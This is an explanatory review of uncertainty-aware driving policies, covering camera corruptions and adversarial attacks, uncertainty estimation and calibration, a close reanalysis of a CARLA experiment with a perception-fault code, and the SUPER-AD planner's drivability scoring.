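# Uncertainty-aware driving policies under noisy and adversarial camera input

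## How a driving policy can take account of an unreliable camera

A driving policy is the rule, usually a trained neural network, that turns what a car's sensors detect into steering, braking and acceleration. Cameras supply much of this input, and some designs use only cameras. Most policies treat the resulting description of the road as correct, so Ryu, Yu and colleagues (2025) call current planners "uncertainty-blind" in *SUPER-AD*. An uncertainty-aware policy also receives an estimate of how reliable the description is, and it can slow down, keep wider margins or stop when the estimated reliability is low.

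The idea comes from computer vision, where researchers wanted networks to attach an error margin to each answer. Kendall and Gal (2017) opened *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* with a fatal crash in May 2016, in which an assisted-driving car's perception system mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky. They suggested that the car might have made a better decision if the system had assigned high uncertainty to its wrong answer. This assumes that the uncertainty estimate would have been high at the right moment and that the car would have responded usefully.

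### One frame, from lens to steering wheel

*End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* (Jiao, Liang and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual steps from camera image to steering in OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance program. A perception network turns each image into a left lane line, a right lane line, a suggested path and a confidence score for each line. The planner blends these into one desired path down the middle of the lane, and the controller calculates the steering angle needed to follow it within the limits of the car's motion. Perception and planning run about 20 times a second.

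Suppose that glare hides the left lane line and the network fits its line to a tar seam half a metre further left. A planner that steers midway between the two lines shifts its path a quarter of a metre to the left, and the controller follows the shifted path accurately. The later steps don't use the image, so they can't distinguish the seam from the paint unless perception passes on something besides the fitted line.

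If a bad image makes the car move wrongly, the camera takes the next frame from the wrong place. This matters most for policies that learned by imitating human drivers. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, explain that once such a policy drifts away from the demonstrations, it meets situations that were rare in training and makes further errors, which can build up until the car leaves its route or collides. Their survey covers end-to-end systems, in which everything from camera to path is trained together. Many of these systems still use the sensors to compute a bird's-eye-view map, a top-down picture of the surroundings, so a bad image can spoil that map too.

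A test's design determines whether it can show this build-up. In an open-loop test, the policy runs on recorded scenes and its actions don't change what follows. Such a test therefore cannot measure accumulating errors or recovery from them, according to *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026). In a closed-loop test, usually run in a simulator, the policy's actions determine what it sees next. *DriveE2E* (2025) uses a hybrid of the two, which replays the recorded motion of other vehicles but renders new images for the car under test. The car's mistakes affect what it sees next, but the other vehicles don't react to them.

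*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published open-loop and closed-loop results. The traditional open-loop measure is the distance between the planner's path and the one the human driver took. Across seven planners, the paper reports a rank correlation of −0.36 between that distance and the closed-loop driving score, where −1 would be perfect agreement. (The seven pairs it prints give about −0.14.) A newer open-loop score, from the NAVSIM benchmark, measures collisions, departures from the road and progress. Across eight planners, its correlation with closed-loop results was 0.90. Open-loop evidence therefore has some value if the score is a good one, though eight planners is a small sample.

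One exception was SafeDrive, a planner that had the best safety sub-scores of the eight and ranked third on NAVSIM, but only fifth in closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its caution, since slow driving and timeouts can lower closed-loop scores. The explanation is plausible but weakly supported, because two planners with lower progress scores than SafeDrive still beat it. Even so, a policy that drives very slowly whenever it is uncertain can avoid collisions but be of little use, so a fair test has to account for the delay.

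The same image change can affect perception and driving to very different degrees. Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, applied the same artificial image changes to a network that labels every pixel as road, vehicle and so on, and to another that drives in two simulators. Simulated snow hardly affected the labelling, reducing overlap with the correct labels from 0.66 to 0.64. With the same snow, the driving network finished only 30% of its runs in one simulator, though 96% in the other. Scattered black and white pixels cut the overlap to 0.41, but the driving network still finished 96% of its runs in the simulator where it had finished 30% with snow. The two networks differ, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of closed-loop driving, but it is a good reason not to infer driving safety from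 a perception score.

### Corruptions, pixel attacks and objects in the scene

A camera perturbation is any change to the image that does not come from the scene, or that comes from something a person has put in the scene to mislead the system. The useful distinctions are who or what controls the perturbation and what that person or process can change.

Corruptions such as fog, glare, blur, dirt on the lens and sensor noise can alter the whole image or any part of it, but nobody controls them or aims them at a particular error. Lambertenghi and colleagues found 38 kinds of image change in the testing literature, some natural and some purely artificial, and dropped those that would leave even a human unable to drive, such as an upside-down road. They capped the strength of the rest just below the point where they could no longer make out the scene themselves.

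In the tests of *PriorEye* (2026), severe synthetic mud on the cameras cut a baseline planner's performance by 53.2%. Engineers can try to repair the perception instead of making the policy allow for its errors, for instance by letting the network adapt to new conditions while the car drives. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that, across six models, this adaptation restored 57.6% of the lost path accuracy in the heaviest fog but reversed only 23.3% of the increase in collisions. In snow, the figures were 26.0% and 19.9%. Most of the added collision risk remained, so there is still reason to design the policy to respond to degraded images.

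A pixel-level attack is an adversarial perturbation that someone computes for a particular network and adds to the digital image. The textbook recipe, which Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, use as a training aid, is

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss)

Here x is the image, and the gradient ∇ₓ gives the direction in which changing each pixel increases the network's error. The attack changes every pixel by the same small step ε in that direction. The default step is 1% of the input range, about 2.5 brightness levels out of 255, which is too small for a person to notice. The attacker needs access to the data between the camera and the network, and this method also requires the network's gradients.

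An adversarial attack does not necessarily do more average damage than bad weather or bad light. *RESBev* (2026) reports that one camera-based detector's score fell from 51.8 on clean images to 30.1 and 28.2 under two gradient attacks, 34.8 in fog and 26.7 in darkness. These scores depend on how severe the experimenters made each condition, so they do not rank the dangers. Unlike darkness, which makes a detector miss things at random, an attacker can try to cause one specific mistake.

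An attacker can also change the road instead of the car. Jiao and colleagues assume an attacker who cannot break into the software or modify the vehicle, but who can study a car of the same model and then place an object where the target car's camera will see it. In their example, the object is a patch on the road that human drivers take for ordinary dirt. Such an object covers only part of the image and has to work from changing distances and angles, but it requires no access to the target car and stays in view over consecutive frames. The camera works properly and records the patch accurately, so a check for a dirty or broken lens would not detect a problem.

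### Two kinds of uncertainty and their estimators

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the input. If a van hides half of a car, or noise obscures a lane line, the image fits several answers, and more training data would not settle which is correct. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the limits of the model's training, and more relevant data would reduce it. Fog can cause both. It hides the far end of the road even from a network with long training in fog, and a network without that training may also misread the part that is still visible.

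To estimate aleatoric uncertainty, engineers have the network output two numbers in place of one: a best guess μ and a variance σ², the squared size of the error it should expect. If y is the true value, training minimises

loss = (y − μ)² / (2σ²) + ½ log σ²

This is, up to a constant, the negative log-likelihood of y under a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. The first term divides the squared error by the predicted variance, so a large variance reduces the penalty for a mistake. The second term penalises a large variance. For an error of 2 metres, the loss is 7.3 if the network predicts a σ of 0.5 metres and 2.3 if it predicts 10 metres. A σ of 2 metres gives 1.2, the lowest loss possible for that error. The network learns to predict the variance from its errors on ordinary training data, so nobody has to label images as uncertain. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues,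 2026) uses this loss to train a vehicle detector, with a separate variance for each position coordinate and dimension of the box the detector draws around an object.

For epistemic uncertainty the standard trick is to get several answers to the same image and see how far they differ. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network several times, each time with a random selection of its units switched off. An ensemble consists of several networks trained separately from different random starting points. In both cases the estimate is the variance of the answers μ₁ … μ_T around their mean μ̄:

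epistemic variance = (1/T) · Σ (μ_t − μ̄)²

Suppose five runs estimate the distance to the car ahead as 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22 metres. The mean is 20 and the variance is 2. If each run also outputs an aleatoric variance of 1, the total variance is 3 and the standard deviation is about 1.7 metres. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues combine the two variances this way for ensembles, and Jiao and colleagues do it for dropout.

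Kendall and Gal tested whether the two estimates behave as their definitions require. They trained networks to estimate distance from single outdoor photographs, using a quarter, a half and then all of a data set. Epistemic variance fell from 7.73 to 4.38 to 2.78, while aleatoric variance stayed close to 0.5. When they gave the fully trained network indoor scenes, which it had never seen, epistemic variance rose to 4.87 but aleatoric variance was 0.46. A policy that receives only the aleatoric estimate may therefore get no warning when a scene is unlike the network's training data. However, Kendall and Gal also found that a network with only one of the two estimators partly uses it to make up for the missing one, so the separation is less clean than these figures suggest.

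The estimate that is more informative for unfamiliar scenes also takes longer to compute. Kendall and Gal's network took 150 milliseconds per image, and the aleatoric output added almost no time. Fifty dropout runs could take 50 times as long, or 7.5 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h covers about 100 metres. Hardware has improved a great deal since 2017, but fifty runs still take about 50 times as long as one if they cannot be done in parallel. Small ensembles need less computation. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tried ensembles of up to 50 networks for image classification and got most of the benefit with five.

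### Calibration

A policy that weighs risks needs an uncertainty estimate that rises when conditions get worse and whose numerical values are accurate. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give the standard definition of calibration, by which 80 out of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8 should be right. They found that the large networks of their day were usually overconfident.

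The expected calibration error, a common summary figure, is computed by grouping predictions into bins by confidence and averaging the gap between mean confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, weighted by bin size. For example, a network might report 200 pedestrian detections, 100 with a confidence of 0.9 and 100 with a confidence of 0.6. If 70 of the first group and 60 of the second are correct, the gaps are 0.2 and 0, so the calibration error is 0.1. For distance estimates with a stated standard deviation, the equivalent check is whether the true distance lies within one standard deviation of the estimate about 68% of the time.

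A well-calibrated uncertainty estimate isn't necessarily useful. Ovadia and colleagues point out that a forecaster who always predicts the overall average is perfectly calibrated but completely uninformative. If one junction in five has a hidden car, an estimator that outputs "20%" at every junction is calibrated but gives the policy no information about the particular junction ahead.

The other problem is that calibration on clean images does not carry over to degraded ones. Engineers often calibrate a trained network with temperature scaling, which divides its raw scores by one constant fitted on held-out data. Ovadia and colleagues tested this and other methods on photographs with 16 kinds of distortion at five strengths. Temperature scaling worked on mild distortions, but its calibration error grew markedly as the distortions got stronger. Ensembles did better on the strong ones. In work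 on driving, Beemelmanns and colleagues point out that corrections of this type are the same for every input, whether or not it resembles the training data. Their method adjusts the correction according to how similar the network's internal features are to those seen in training, and it improved calibration on shifted data for both a camera detector and a laser-based one.

It is unclear whether ensembles solve the problem for road images. *Extracting Uncertainty Estimates from Mixtures of Experts for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) tested pixel labelling on driving scenes under 19 corruptions. Ensembles often had the lowest calibration error, but a competing method was better at separating right labels from wrong ones, which may matter more for a policy that must decide when to brake. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026), also on pixel labelling, finds that ensembles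 improve the labels under corruption but do not reliably correct the confidence estimates.

### Four routes into behaviour

The simplest way to use an uncertainty estimate is to give it to the policy as an extra input. Grabowsky, Mütze and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?*, describe this in terms of reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. The true state is where every vehicle actually is, and the observation is what perception delivers, which may omit a vehicle. The policy chooses actions from the observation alone, so it cannot react to any part of the state that the observation doesn't reflect. They therefore add an entry to the observation that describes the current fault in perception. The policy has to learn a rule such as "slow down when unsure" during training, rather than have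 an engineer write it, so the training data must contain both the faults and the estimates that accompany them.

Alternatively, the estimate can act as a weight. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026) applies weights to image features, the intermediate quantities a network computes for each region of a picture. A local gate reduces the influence of damaged regions within each sensor's data, and a set of trust weights divides influence between the camera and a laser scanner. Weights can also be applied later, to candidate paths. OpenPilot's original planner does this when it blends lane lines and a suggested path by confidence, and Ryu and colleagues use an uncertainty-aware map of drivable road when choosing a path. Weights that divide up a fixed total shift influence from worse evidence to better, so if all the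 evidence is equally bad, they change nothing and another mechanism has to slow the car.

A more defensive design considers a set of possible true states instead of a single best guess, and picks the action whose worst outcome over that set is least bad. With the mean of 20 metres and standard deviation of 1.7 metres from the example above, a set of two standard deviations either way runs from about 16.5 to 23.5 metres, and the car brakes as if the gap were 16.5. The policy ignores how likely each state in the set is, so the designer's main choice is the size of the set. It must be large enough to include the true state, but if it is so large that it includes a hidden car behind every obstacle, the car never moves.

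Finally, the estimate can trigger a fallback when it crosses a threshold. Guo and colleagues describe a similar idea, writing that a car whose detector is unsure about an obstruction should rely more on its other sensors for braking. Other fallbacks are slowing down, stopping safely or handing control to a driver. A trigger is easy to inspect and to add to an existing system, but it needs a very low false-alarm rate because it makes so many decisions. At 20 frames a second, a camera produces 72,000 frames an hour, so a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand would mean 72 false alarms an hour if a single frame could set off the trigger. Designers can also combine this approach with others. Jiao and colleagues, for example, use low confidence as a trigger and then weight the lane lines by uncertainty.

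### What a warning is worth

An invented example shows when it helps to account for an unreliable camera. A car waits at a junction with a partly blocked view. "Go" earns 10 points if the road is clear and loses 100 if a car is hidden there. "Wait" earns 0. A hidden car is present 20% of the time.

Without further information, going scores an average of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12 points, so the best policy always waits and scores 0. Going is better than waiting only if the chance of a hidden car is below 1 in 11, about 9%.

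Now add a warning flag. It is on 30% of the time, and in 60% of those cases there is a hidden car. That fixes how often each combination occurs:

| | Hidden car | Clear road |
|---|---|---|
| Flag on | 18% | 12% |
| Flag off | 2% | 68% |

With the flag off, the chance of a hidden car is 2 in 70, just under 3%, and going is worthwhile. A policy that goes only then earns 0.68 × 10 − 0.02 × 100 = 4.8 points per decision, averaged over all decisions, including those where it waits. The uninformed policy never leaves the junction and scores 0, so the information is worth 4.8 points per decision. All of this gain comes from letting the car move, since the uninformed policy was already safe. The informed policy also causes collisions in 2% of all decisions. Under this scoring, the benefit of moving outweighs those collisions, but a regulator might disagree.

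Extra information, such as the flag, cannot hurt an agent that understands what it means and chooses optimally. The agent can always ignore the flag and act as before, so the best policy with the flag does at least as well as the best policy without it.

Real driving policies can fail to meet both conditions. Training on limited data seldom yields the optimal policy, and a policy can learn to use an extra input incorrectly. Going whenever the flag is on contributes 0.12 × 10 − 0.18 × 100 = −16.8 points. A poorly trained policy that goes whenever the flag is off, and a third of the time when it is on, earns 4.8 − 5.6 = −0.8 points, which is worse than having no flag and waiting.

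What a policy has learned about the flag no longer holds if the flag's reliability changes after training. Suppose that in fog the flag is still on 30% of the time but is unrelated to hidden cars. The policy still treats "off" as a 3% risk when the risk is 20%, and it now loses 8.4 points per decision. A smaller change can also do harm: the flag missed one hidden car in ten in the original example, and once it misses about one in three, the policy that relies on it does worse than one that always waits. Fog can cause such changes, and so can an attacker who can hide a car and keep the flag off.

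## A simulated driver told exactly when its perception is wrong

The warning flag at the junction missed some hidden cars and raised some false alarms. In a February 2025 study, Grabowsky and colleagues avoided these errors by giving a simulated driver a warning that is always correct and identifies which vehicles its perception has missed. If knowing about perceptual errors helps a driving policy at all, it ought to help here. According to the paper's abstract, the informed driver adapts to the situation and "in general accomplishes its task faster". But the appendix tables show that in the main test it finished a third of its drives, while a driver without the warning finished well over half.

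### The road, the missing cars and the code

The experiment runs in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The agent's car is in a line of traffic on a straight road, with two cars ahead and one behind, and has to cover 150 metres as fast as possible without a collision. The policy controls only throttle and brake. The car in front keeps speeding up and slowing down, so the task is essentially to follow it at a sensible distance.

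The policy receives the surrounding traffic as a coarse bird's-eye-view mask of 4 by 25 cells, rather than as camera images. The researchers simulate perception errors by deleting vehicles from this mask. A deleted car is still on the road, and the agent can still hit it. The mask has five possible cases: it is correct, or it lacks the car behind, the nearest car ahead, both cars ahead, or all three. In the mixed condition, the simulator picks one of the five at random, keeps it for between 50 and 400 time steps and then picks again. The four-bit code identifies the current case to the agent.

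An agent earns 100 points for finishing the drive. The episode ends with a 50-point penalty if the agent collides, takes more than 7,500 time steps, or moves less than 3 metres in 500 steps. The agents learn by PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement-learning method that makes well-rewarded actions more likely and limits how far each update can change the policy. Training lasted two million time steps. Each policy chooses an action from the current observation alone.

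Grabowsky and colleagues trained three agents. The first, called "clean-trained" here, always had a correct mask in training. The other two trained in the mixed condition, the informed agent with the code and the uninformed agent without it. Each agent then drove 60 test episodes per condition. The table gives averages, and "gap" means the distance to the car in front.

| Test | Agent | Distance (m) | Braking (% of steps) | Gap (m) | Episode length (steps) | Finished (%) |
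|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct mask | Clean-trained | 141.3 | 57 | 23.0 | 3,227 | 85 |
| | Uninformed | 136.8 | 62 | 29.2 | 3,343 | 70 |
| | Informed | 124.6 | 57 | 24.4 | 2,546 | 60 |
| Nearest car ahead deleted | Clean-trained | 43.8 | 15 | 24.9 | 327 | 0 |
| | Uninformed | 98.5 | 58 | 31.7 | 1,654 | 3.3 |
| | Informed | 93.9 | 53 | 30.5 | 1,656 | 0 |
| Both cars ahead deleted | Clean-trained | 43.8 | 17 | 24.8 | 329 | 0 |
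| | Uninformed | 103.5 | 62 | 32.4 | 2,202 | 10 |
| | Informed | 96.3 | 52 | 28.7 | 1,532 | 1.7 |
| All three cars deleted | Clean-trained | 43.4 | 17 | 24.9 | 329 | 0 |
| | Uninformed | 45.9 | 95 | 109.9 | 7,415 | 1.7 |
| | Informed | 80.1 | 83 | 77.6 | 6,003 | 0 |
| Mixed | Clean-trained | 53.0 | 22 | 22.7 | 552 | 0 |
| | Uninformed | 132.8 | 70 | 38.4 | 3,818 | 58.3 |
| | Informed | 115.9 | 57 | 29.4 | 2,516 | 33.3 |

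The paper states only some of the completion rates directly. The others can be calculated from the "Done" columns of its comparison tables, which give differences between agents in percentage points. The clean-trained agent finished 85% of drives with a correct mask and none in the mixed test. The uninformed agent's rates were 15 points lower and 58.33 points higher, or 70% and 58.33%. The informed agent's rates were 10 and 25 points below the uninformed agent's, or 60% and 33.33%. However, the comparison tables contain errors. One lists the uninformed agent's episodes with all cars deleted as 1.04 times as long as the clean-trained agent's, although the averages are 7,415 and 329 steps. The paper's text also gives about 70% for the uninformed agent with a correct mask and 33.33% for the informed agent in the mixed test, which supports the main comparison, but the 60% figure relies on a single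 table entry.

### The large effect came from training on faults

When the mask omits a car ahead, the clean-trained agent accelerates into that car after about 330 steps. The uninformed agent trained in the mixed condition keeps a larger gap, brakes more and finishes 35 of 60 mixed drives, while the clean-trained agent finishes none. When perception has no errors, however, the mixed-trained agent finishes 42 drives, compared with 51 for the clean-trained agent. *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation in Denied Sensor Environments* (2024) similarly reports that, among policies that navigate by laser scanner, those trained with sensor noise did consistently worse than the ordinary policy when there was no noise.

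The uninformed agent can be extremely cautious. With all three cars deleted, it brakes 95% of the time and nearly always reaches the time limit, covering 45.9 metres on average. The minimum-movement rule requires 3 metres in every 500 steps, or 45 metres over a full episode. The agent seems to have learned to creep at about the slowest pace that avoids the penalty for standing still.

Adding the code made the agent less cautious and less successful. In the mixed test it finished 20 of 60 drives, while the uninformed agent finished 35. Treating the drives as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8 to 42 percentage points for the difference, so luck in the test drives probably doesn't explain it. With a correct mask the difference was 6 drives, which could easily be chance.

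### Was the informed agent faster?

Grabowsky and colleagues point to the informed agent's shorter episodes, less frequent braking and smaller gaps. They also interpret its shorter distance in the mixed test as a sign of slightly less defensive driving. But a crash ends an episode, so crashing more often shortens both the average episode and distance. The clean-trained agent has by far the shortest episodes whenever a car ahead is missing, and finishes none of them.

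Dividing distance by time removes part of this problem. In the mixed test the informed agent covered 0.046 metres per step and the uninformed agent 0.035, so it did move about a third faster while it was driving. (The paper prints 0.0489 for the informed agent, which is the figure for the correct mask in the row above and does not match the printed distance and time.)

An agent that moves faster doesn't necessarily complete drives faster. If each agent started a new drive as soon as the last one ended, the uninformed agent would complete one about every 6,500 steps in the mixed test, and the informed agent one about every 7,500. The uninformed agent would get more done even if crashes had no penalty beyond the lost progress. With a correct mask the order reverses, at about 4,800 steps for the uninformed agent and 4,200 for the informed one. The claim that the informed agent is faster therefore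 has some support when perception is working, but none in the mixed condition the agents trained on.

The evidence for adaptation is also mixed. The paper follows one drive in which the informed agent moves closer to the car ahead when the code indicates a correct mask, slowly drops back when a car ahead disappears, and approaches to 10 or 15 metres when only the car behind is missing. On average it leaves a gap 4 to 6 metres larger when one or both cars ahead are missing than when the mask is correct, but it also drives faster. It covers 0.049 metres per step with a correct mask, 0.057 with the nearest car deleted and 0.063 with both cars ahead deleted, even though the code marks the deletion every time. It slows down sharply only when all three cars are missing. Crashes cut these drives short, so the speeds come from different stretches of road, but they are hard to reconcile with the paper's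 conclusion that the agent drives more defensively when its perception is faulty.

### Why a correct warning could lower completion

An optimal agent could have ignored the code and done at least as well as the uninformed one, so something must have gone wrong in training. The informed agent fails by following the car ahead too closely. The nearest car is missing in three of the five cases, and a case lasts 180 steps on average, so once that car disappears, it stays missing for about 450 steps. In that time the informed agent covers 21 metres with an average gap of 29 metres, while the uninformed agent covers 16 metres with an average gap of 38 metres. These margins are rough because the car ahead is usually moving too, but a large gap helps a policy avoid a collision even when it can't detect that the car is missing, and the informed agent lost much of that protection.

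One possible reason, though unlikely to be the full explanation, is that the reward favours speed over finishing. The informed agent earned less of the reward it was trained to maximise, averaging 84% of the uninformed agent's in the mixed test. Still, the reward does seem to give agents little incentive to finish. The informed agent finished 20 drives at +100 and failed 40 at −50, which cancel exactly, so its average reward must have come entirely from points collected along the way. Training also discounts future reward by a factor of 0.999 per step, so a 100-point bonus 3,000 steps ahead is worth only about 5 points at the start. All three agents had this reward, so it can explain why they learned to finish so unreliably but not why the code made things worse.

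Short training is a more plausible explanation. Two million steps amount to 500 to 800 drives of the length seen in the mixed test, or more if many early drives ended in crashes. The clean-trained agent needed about 500 episodes before it finished regularly, and it had only one case to learn. The informed agent also had to learn what each code meant and how to respond to it. Until it did, the code only added four inputs that it could respond to wrongly.

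The code may also have been less useful than it appears. There is always one car behind and two ahead, so each of the five cases leaves a different pattern in the mask if all three cars are close enough to appear in it. The uninformed agent crept when the mask was empty, which suggests that it had learned to recognize at least one of these patterns. The code helps most when a car could be missing either because the simulator deleted it or because it is out of range.

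The agent also needs memory to make full use of a warning. A policy without memory learns from the code that a car is missing but has no record of where it was, whereas a human driver whose view suddenly goes dark remembers that there was a car 20 metres ahead. *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (2026) notes that policies without memory are suboptimal in general when one observation does not reveal the full state. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026), a simulated drone trained with PPO levelled off at about 10% success with three other aircraft nearby, while a version with memory passed 75%. Adding memory does not guarantee a good policy, however. In some of the tests in *The act of remembering* (2020), about half the PPO runs with a common type of memory ended in poor policies.

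Jansen, one of Grabowsky's co-authors, has since worked on a more explicit kind of memory. *Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations* (Schäfers, Krale and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that keeps a probability for each possible state of the world and updates it with every image. When the image classifier is too uncertain, the planner either discards its output or gives it less weight. Suppose the planner is 90% sure that a car is close ahead, and then the classifier reports a clear road. If the planner treats that report as 95% reliable, its belief in the car falls to 32%. If it discards the report, the belief stays near 90% and changes only to reflect how the cars are expected to move. In tests on small planning problems with complex images, accounting for uncertainty made the planner more robust to corrupted images.

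Lack of memory limited both CARLA agents, but it cannot by itself explain why the informed one did worse. Even without memory, an agent could probably have finished safely by driving at about half the usual pace. It would have needed some 7,000 steps to cover 150 metres, which is within the limit, and the traffic ahead would normally have pulled away from it. None of the three agents learned to do this reliably.

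Finally, the result could be due to chance in training. Grabowsky and colleagues compare one selected policy per agent and do not state how many times they repeated the training from different random starting points (seeds). They also chose each policy using only 20 validation drives. Scores can vary widely between seeds. In Haklidir's *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?* (2026), one training method scored 55.6, 115.8 and 117.3 with three different seeds in a highway simulator where half of the surrounding vehicles were invisible at any step. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) reports that outcomes in CARLA can vary even when the traffic seed is fixed. The confidence interval above covers chance in the test drives but not in the training. Showing that the code harms or helps would require retraining each agent several times.

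### Other policies with uncertainty as an input

No one appears to have directly replicated the CARLA experiment. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) covers nearly a hundred CARLA studies and finds that training seldom includes risk-sensitive decision making. The closest comparisons come from other tasks, and their results are more encouraging.

Alarcon Granadeno and Cleland-Huang (2026), in *DOBB*, trained simulated robots to avoid each other when they know positions only approximately. One policy received the estimated positions. Another, trained in the same environment, also received error bounds on the positions and details of each robot's motion and limits, such as its maximum acceleration. Over three training runs each, the policy without these inputs failed in 10–11% of test scenarios and the policy with them in 4–6%. The uncertainty information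 doesn't explain all of the improvement, because the motion data are also useful on their own.

The informed policy did not keep its advantage under every change in conditions. When the robots responded instantly to commands, which they had never done in training, it failed in 22.5% of scenarios on average, with a standard deviation of 15.2 points between training runs. The uninformed policy's failure rate stayed at 9.5% (standard deviation 1.5 points). As with the junction flag in fog, the informed policy had probably learned to rely on relationships that no longer held.

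The paper's own design leaves less for the policy to learn. It draws a box around each robot and enlarges it by 2.24 standard deviations of the position error, so a standard deviation of 0.2 metres adds about 0.45 metres on each side. It then extends the box to cover the robot's next movement and its stopping distance. The policy receives the gaps and overlaps between boxes, and it loses reward when they overlap. This version failed in 2.6% of scenarios on average and in 2.3% when the robots responded instantly. With the boxes but the old reward, it failed in 13.8% of the instant-response scenarios, so much of the improvement came from the new reward. The policy can get the room it needs to leave directly from the size of the boxes, whereas the CARLA agent had to learn through collisions what gap each four-bit code calls for.

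An earlier CARLA study, *Driving Through Ghosts* (Bühler, Gaidon and colleagues, 2020), examined the opposite perceptual error, detecting cars that are not there. It trained a policy to imitate an autopilot from a bird's-eye-view map in which the detector's confidence sets how strongly each vehicle appears. With false vehicles in the map, a policy that ignored confidence slowed from 4.2 to 3.2 metres per second, while the policy with confidence values stayed at 4.2. The faster policy collided in 5% of runs and the slower one in none, but Bühler and colleagues attach little statistical weight to this difference. The result resembles the junction example, where information allowed the car to move. However, only the policy with confidence values had trained on false vehicles, so its advantage may come partly from that training.

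*Uncertainty-Aware Perception for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, a thesis by Vath that Jansen co-supervised, also reports a positive result with PPO, using estimated confidence. The agent received calibrated confidence scores from an object detector. It succeeded in 56% of attempts, compared with 33% for the baseline, and learned to approach doubtful obstacles to find out what they were. That strategy is sensible in the thesis's 3D game environment, but a car at speed often cannot safely approach an obstacle to identify it.

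### An exact code and an estimated one

Grabowsky and colleagues used a code that would not be available on a real road. Their simulator can identify the missing car because the simulator removed it. A real system would have to estimate which cars are missing from its perception using images, and would raise false alarms and miss some errors. The study includes no images, estimator or attacker.

Vehicles that the detector misses are particularly hard for an estimator to handle. A detector scores its confidence only in the objects it reports, so when it misses a car entirely, the policy receives no low score as a warning. Bühler and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming a detector that misses almost nothing, in exchange for false alarms.

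Disagreement between several models does not necessarily help either. Haklidir trained an ensemble of five networks to predict the agent's next observation and used their disagreement to decide how closely the agent should follow a teacher that could see everything. Hidden vehicles appeared as zeros in both the networks' inputs and their prediction targets, so the networks could agree even when vehicles were missing. Within about 3,000 of the 50,000 training steps, their disagreement was so low that the teacher's influence had fallen to its minimum. Haklidir suggests training the ensemble to predict the full traffic situation, which is available in simulation, but has not tested this.

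## A planner that scores paths by how sure it is that the road is drivable

A detector gives no confidence score for a car it has missed. For the road surface, a planner can avoid this problem by dividing the surroundings into a grid and estimating how likely each cell is to be drivable. SUPER-AD, which Ryu and colleagues released in November 2025, computes this grid as a bird's-eye-view map from cameras alone and uses it to choose among candidate paths. On recorded driving, it left the road less often than planners that also had a laser scanner. Ryu and colleagues did not test it on artificially damaged or manipulated images, so its robustness to them is only inferred.

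### From class scores to a drivability score

A segmentation network normally outputs one score per class for each cell, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. SUPER-AD's network outputs two numbers per class, a mean μ and a spread σ. The planner draws T random sets of scores, converts each set into probabilities and averages them:

p̄ = (1/T) · Σ softmax(μ + σ · ε_t)

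Each ε_t is noise drawn from a standard normal distribution. The draws come after the network has run, so they take far less compute than the repeated runs of Monte Carlo dropout. The spread represents aleatoric uncertainty, for example from sensor noise, occlusion or distance.

The planner then adds up the averaged probabilities of all drivable classes. The sum, p, is its estimate that the car can drive on the cell. Binary entropy measures how undecided that estimate is, from 0 at certainty to 1 at p = 0.5:

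H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The cell's final score mixes p with a neutral value of 0.5:

S = p(1 − H) + 0.5H

For p = 0.9, this gives 0.9 × 0.531 + 0.5 × 0.469, or about 0.71.

| Probability drivable (p) | Entropy (H) | Score (S) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.081 | 0.95 |
| 0.9 | 0.469 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 | 0.971 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.469 | 0.29 |

The formula moves every score towards 0.5. The cell at 0.6 ends up barely above 0.5, and the cell at 0.1 gets a score higher than its probability.

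H depends only on p, and S always rises with p, so the entropy step can change the gap between two cells' scores but never which cell ranks higher. The learned spread therefore affects the planner only through the averaging. In a simplified cell with two classes, where the drivable class leads by 2.2, p is 0.90 with no spread. If the lead has a standard deviation of 3, the average falls to about 0.74 and S drops from 0.71 to 0.54.

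A network with no spread would also give 0.74 if its lead were about 1. The planner would treat the two networks the same, and their main training loss would also be the same because it depends only on the averaged probability of the correct class. Learning a spread may still improve the network's probabilities, but it gives the planner no separate warning.

### The weakest cell on a path

SUPER-AD takes its candidate paths from DiffusionDrive, an existing planner that generates several paths by refining noisy ones. SUPER-AD scores each candidate by the lowest S along its length and weights its chance of selection by that score. It discards any path that crosses a cell classified as not drivable.

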